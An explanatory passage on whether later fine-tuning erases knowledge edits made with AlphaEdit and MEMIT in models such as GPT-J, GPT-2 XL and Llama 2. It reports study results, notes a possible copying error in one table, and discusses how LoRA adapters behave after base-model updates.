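Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, which can erase the edits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of models, edits and training methods. The table shows how often edits still worked after fine-tuning on common-sense questions unrelated to the edited facts.

| 1,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
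|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

MEMIT's edits often survived later training better than AlphaEdit's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA training lowered the score by 9.7 points for MEMIT and 35.4 for AlphaEdit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it stores facts in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them.

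Some of the decline may come from a general change in how the models answer questions. In the WISE experiments, an unedited Llama-2-7B scored 36% on ZsRE, more than the edited model scored here after full fine-tuning. But *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL retained edited facts less well than facts from its original training, so edits seem especially fragile.

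Cheng and colleagues also report that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training every layer. This surprising result may come from a copying error. The table behind it lists Llama 2's scores after all-layer training as 98% and 90.55%, which are exactly GPT-2 XL's scores in the main results. In the main results, Llama 2's scores after all-layer training are between 48% and 66%. If those scores are correct, training every layer erased at least about as many edits as training only the unedited layers.

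Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the model's old answer. One edit changed a model's answer about where a person worked from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A developer who wants to keep corrections should therefore save them as text, test them after each training run and reapply any that fail.

These studies don't cover the reverse case, in which a developer updates the base model and keeps an old adapter. The adapter's effect can change because it depends on hidden states that the base model computes. In the earlier two-by-two LoRA example, the adapter adds $(-1, -2)$ to the output for the input $(1, 2)$. If an update to earlier layers changed that input to $(2, 1)$, the same adapter would add $(1, 2)$. A small update might do little harm, but the adapter wouldn't work with a new model whose matrices were a different size.
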